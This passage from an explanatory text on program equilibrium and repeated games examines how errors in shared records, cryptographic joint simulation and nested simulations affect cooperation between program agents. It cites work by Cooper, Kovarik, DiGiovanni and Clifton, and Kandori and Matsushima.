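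Their device creates the shared stored record that win-stay, lose-shift needs. If it records one action wrongly, both agents see the same error, so both defect at the next step and cooperate at the one after. If each entry is wrong with probability δ, the agents defect at a rate of about 2δ, always together, so neither exploits the other. But an agent that misreads a correct record still defects alone.

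Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared random numbers as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device. Each player's machine computes its own copy of the record, and the copies match unless there is an error. An error on Ada's machine changes only her copy, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma she may defect while Ben cooperates. In the pirates' game, an error may lead one pirate to hire a lawyer when no one else does, which costs him a gold piece and protects nobody.

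Kovarik and colleagues suggest that players could also run the joint simulation themselves, using cryptographic tools so that nobody learns anything if one player deviates from its share of the computation. An accidental fault in one share would presumably have the same effect, so both players would have no record and would have to use their fallback.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a design by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), who study commitments to disclose private information. The programs share a device that determines only when the simulations stop. It gives the same answer to all programs at the same depth of nesting, so a program can simulate several opponents and still halt. Each program plays its part of an agreed outcome if all its simulated opponents do, and otherwise punishes the one that deviated.

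A single false defection first affects one program's view of one opponent, then spreads upwards. With three players, each run simulates two others, so a chain of depth 5 becomes a tree of 62 simulations. If every run punishes whenever it reads a deviation, and α is 0.01, the real run plays its agreed part only 54% of the time at that depth, compared with 95% for a single chain. Storing each program's answer at each step reduces the number of readings that matter to 24 and raises the figure to 79%. An occasional wrong stopping signal does little harm, because the program that receives it stops one level too early or too late. But if the signals became independent, the simulations would multiply again, and for small ε most games would never end.

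DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs return the probability of each action they might take, and other programs can read these probabilities directly, so a coin flip by Ben's program can't look like a deviation. However, a program that checks for exact agreement could mistake a rounding difference in a probability for a deviation.

Players whose separate records may disagree could also compare them. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes a folk theorem by Kandori and Matsushima (1998) for repeated games in which each player receives only a private, imperfect signal of what the others did. The players announce their signals and base their actions only on the announcements, which serve as a common record. To keep the announcements honest, the strategies make each player's future payoff independent of what that player announces. The theorem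 also requires signals that distinguish deviations by different players, and Ada's single sample in the game with Ben and Dana didn't do that.
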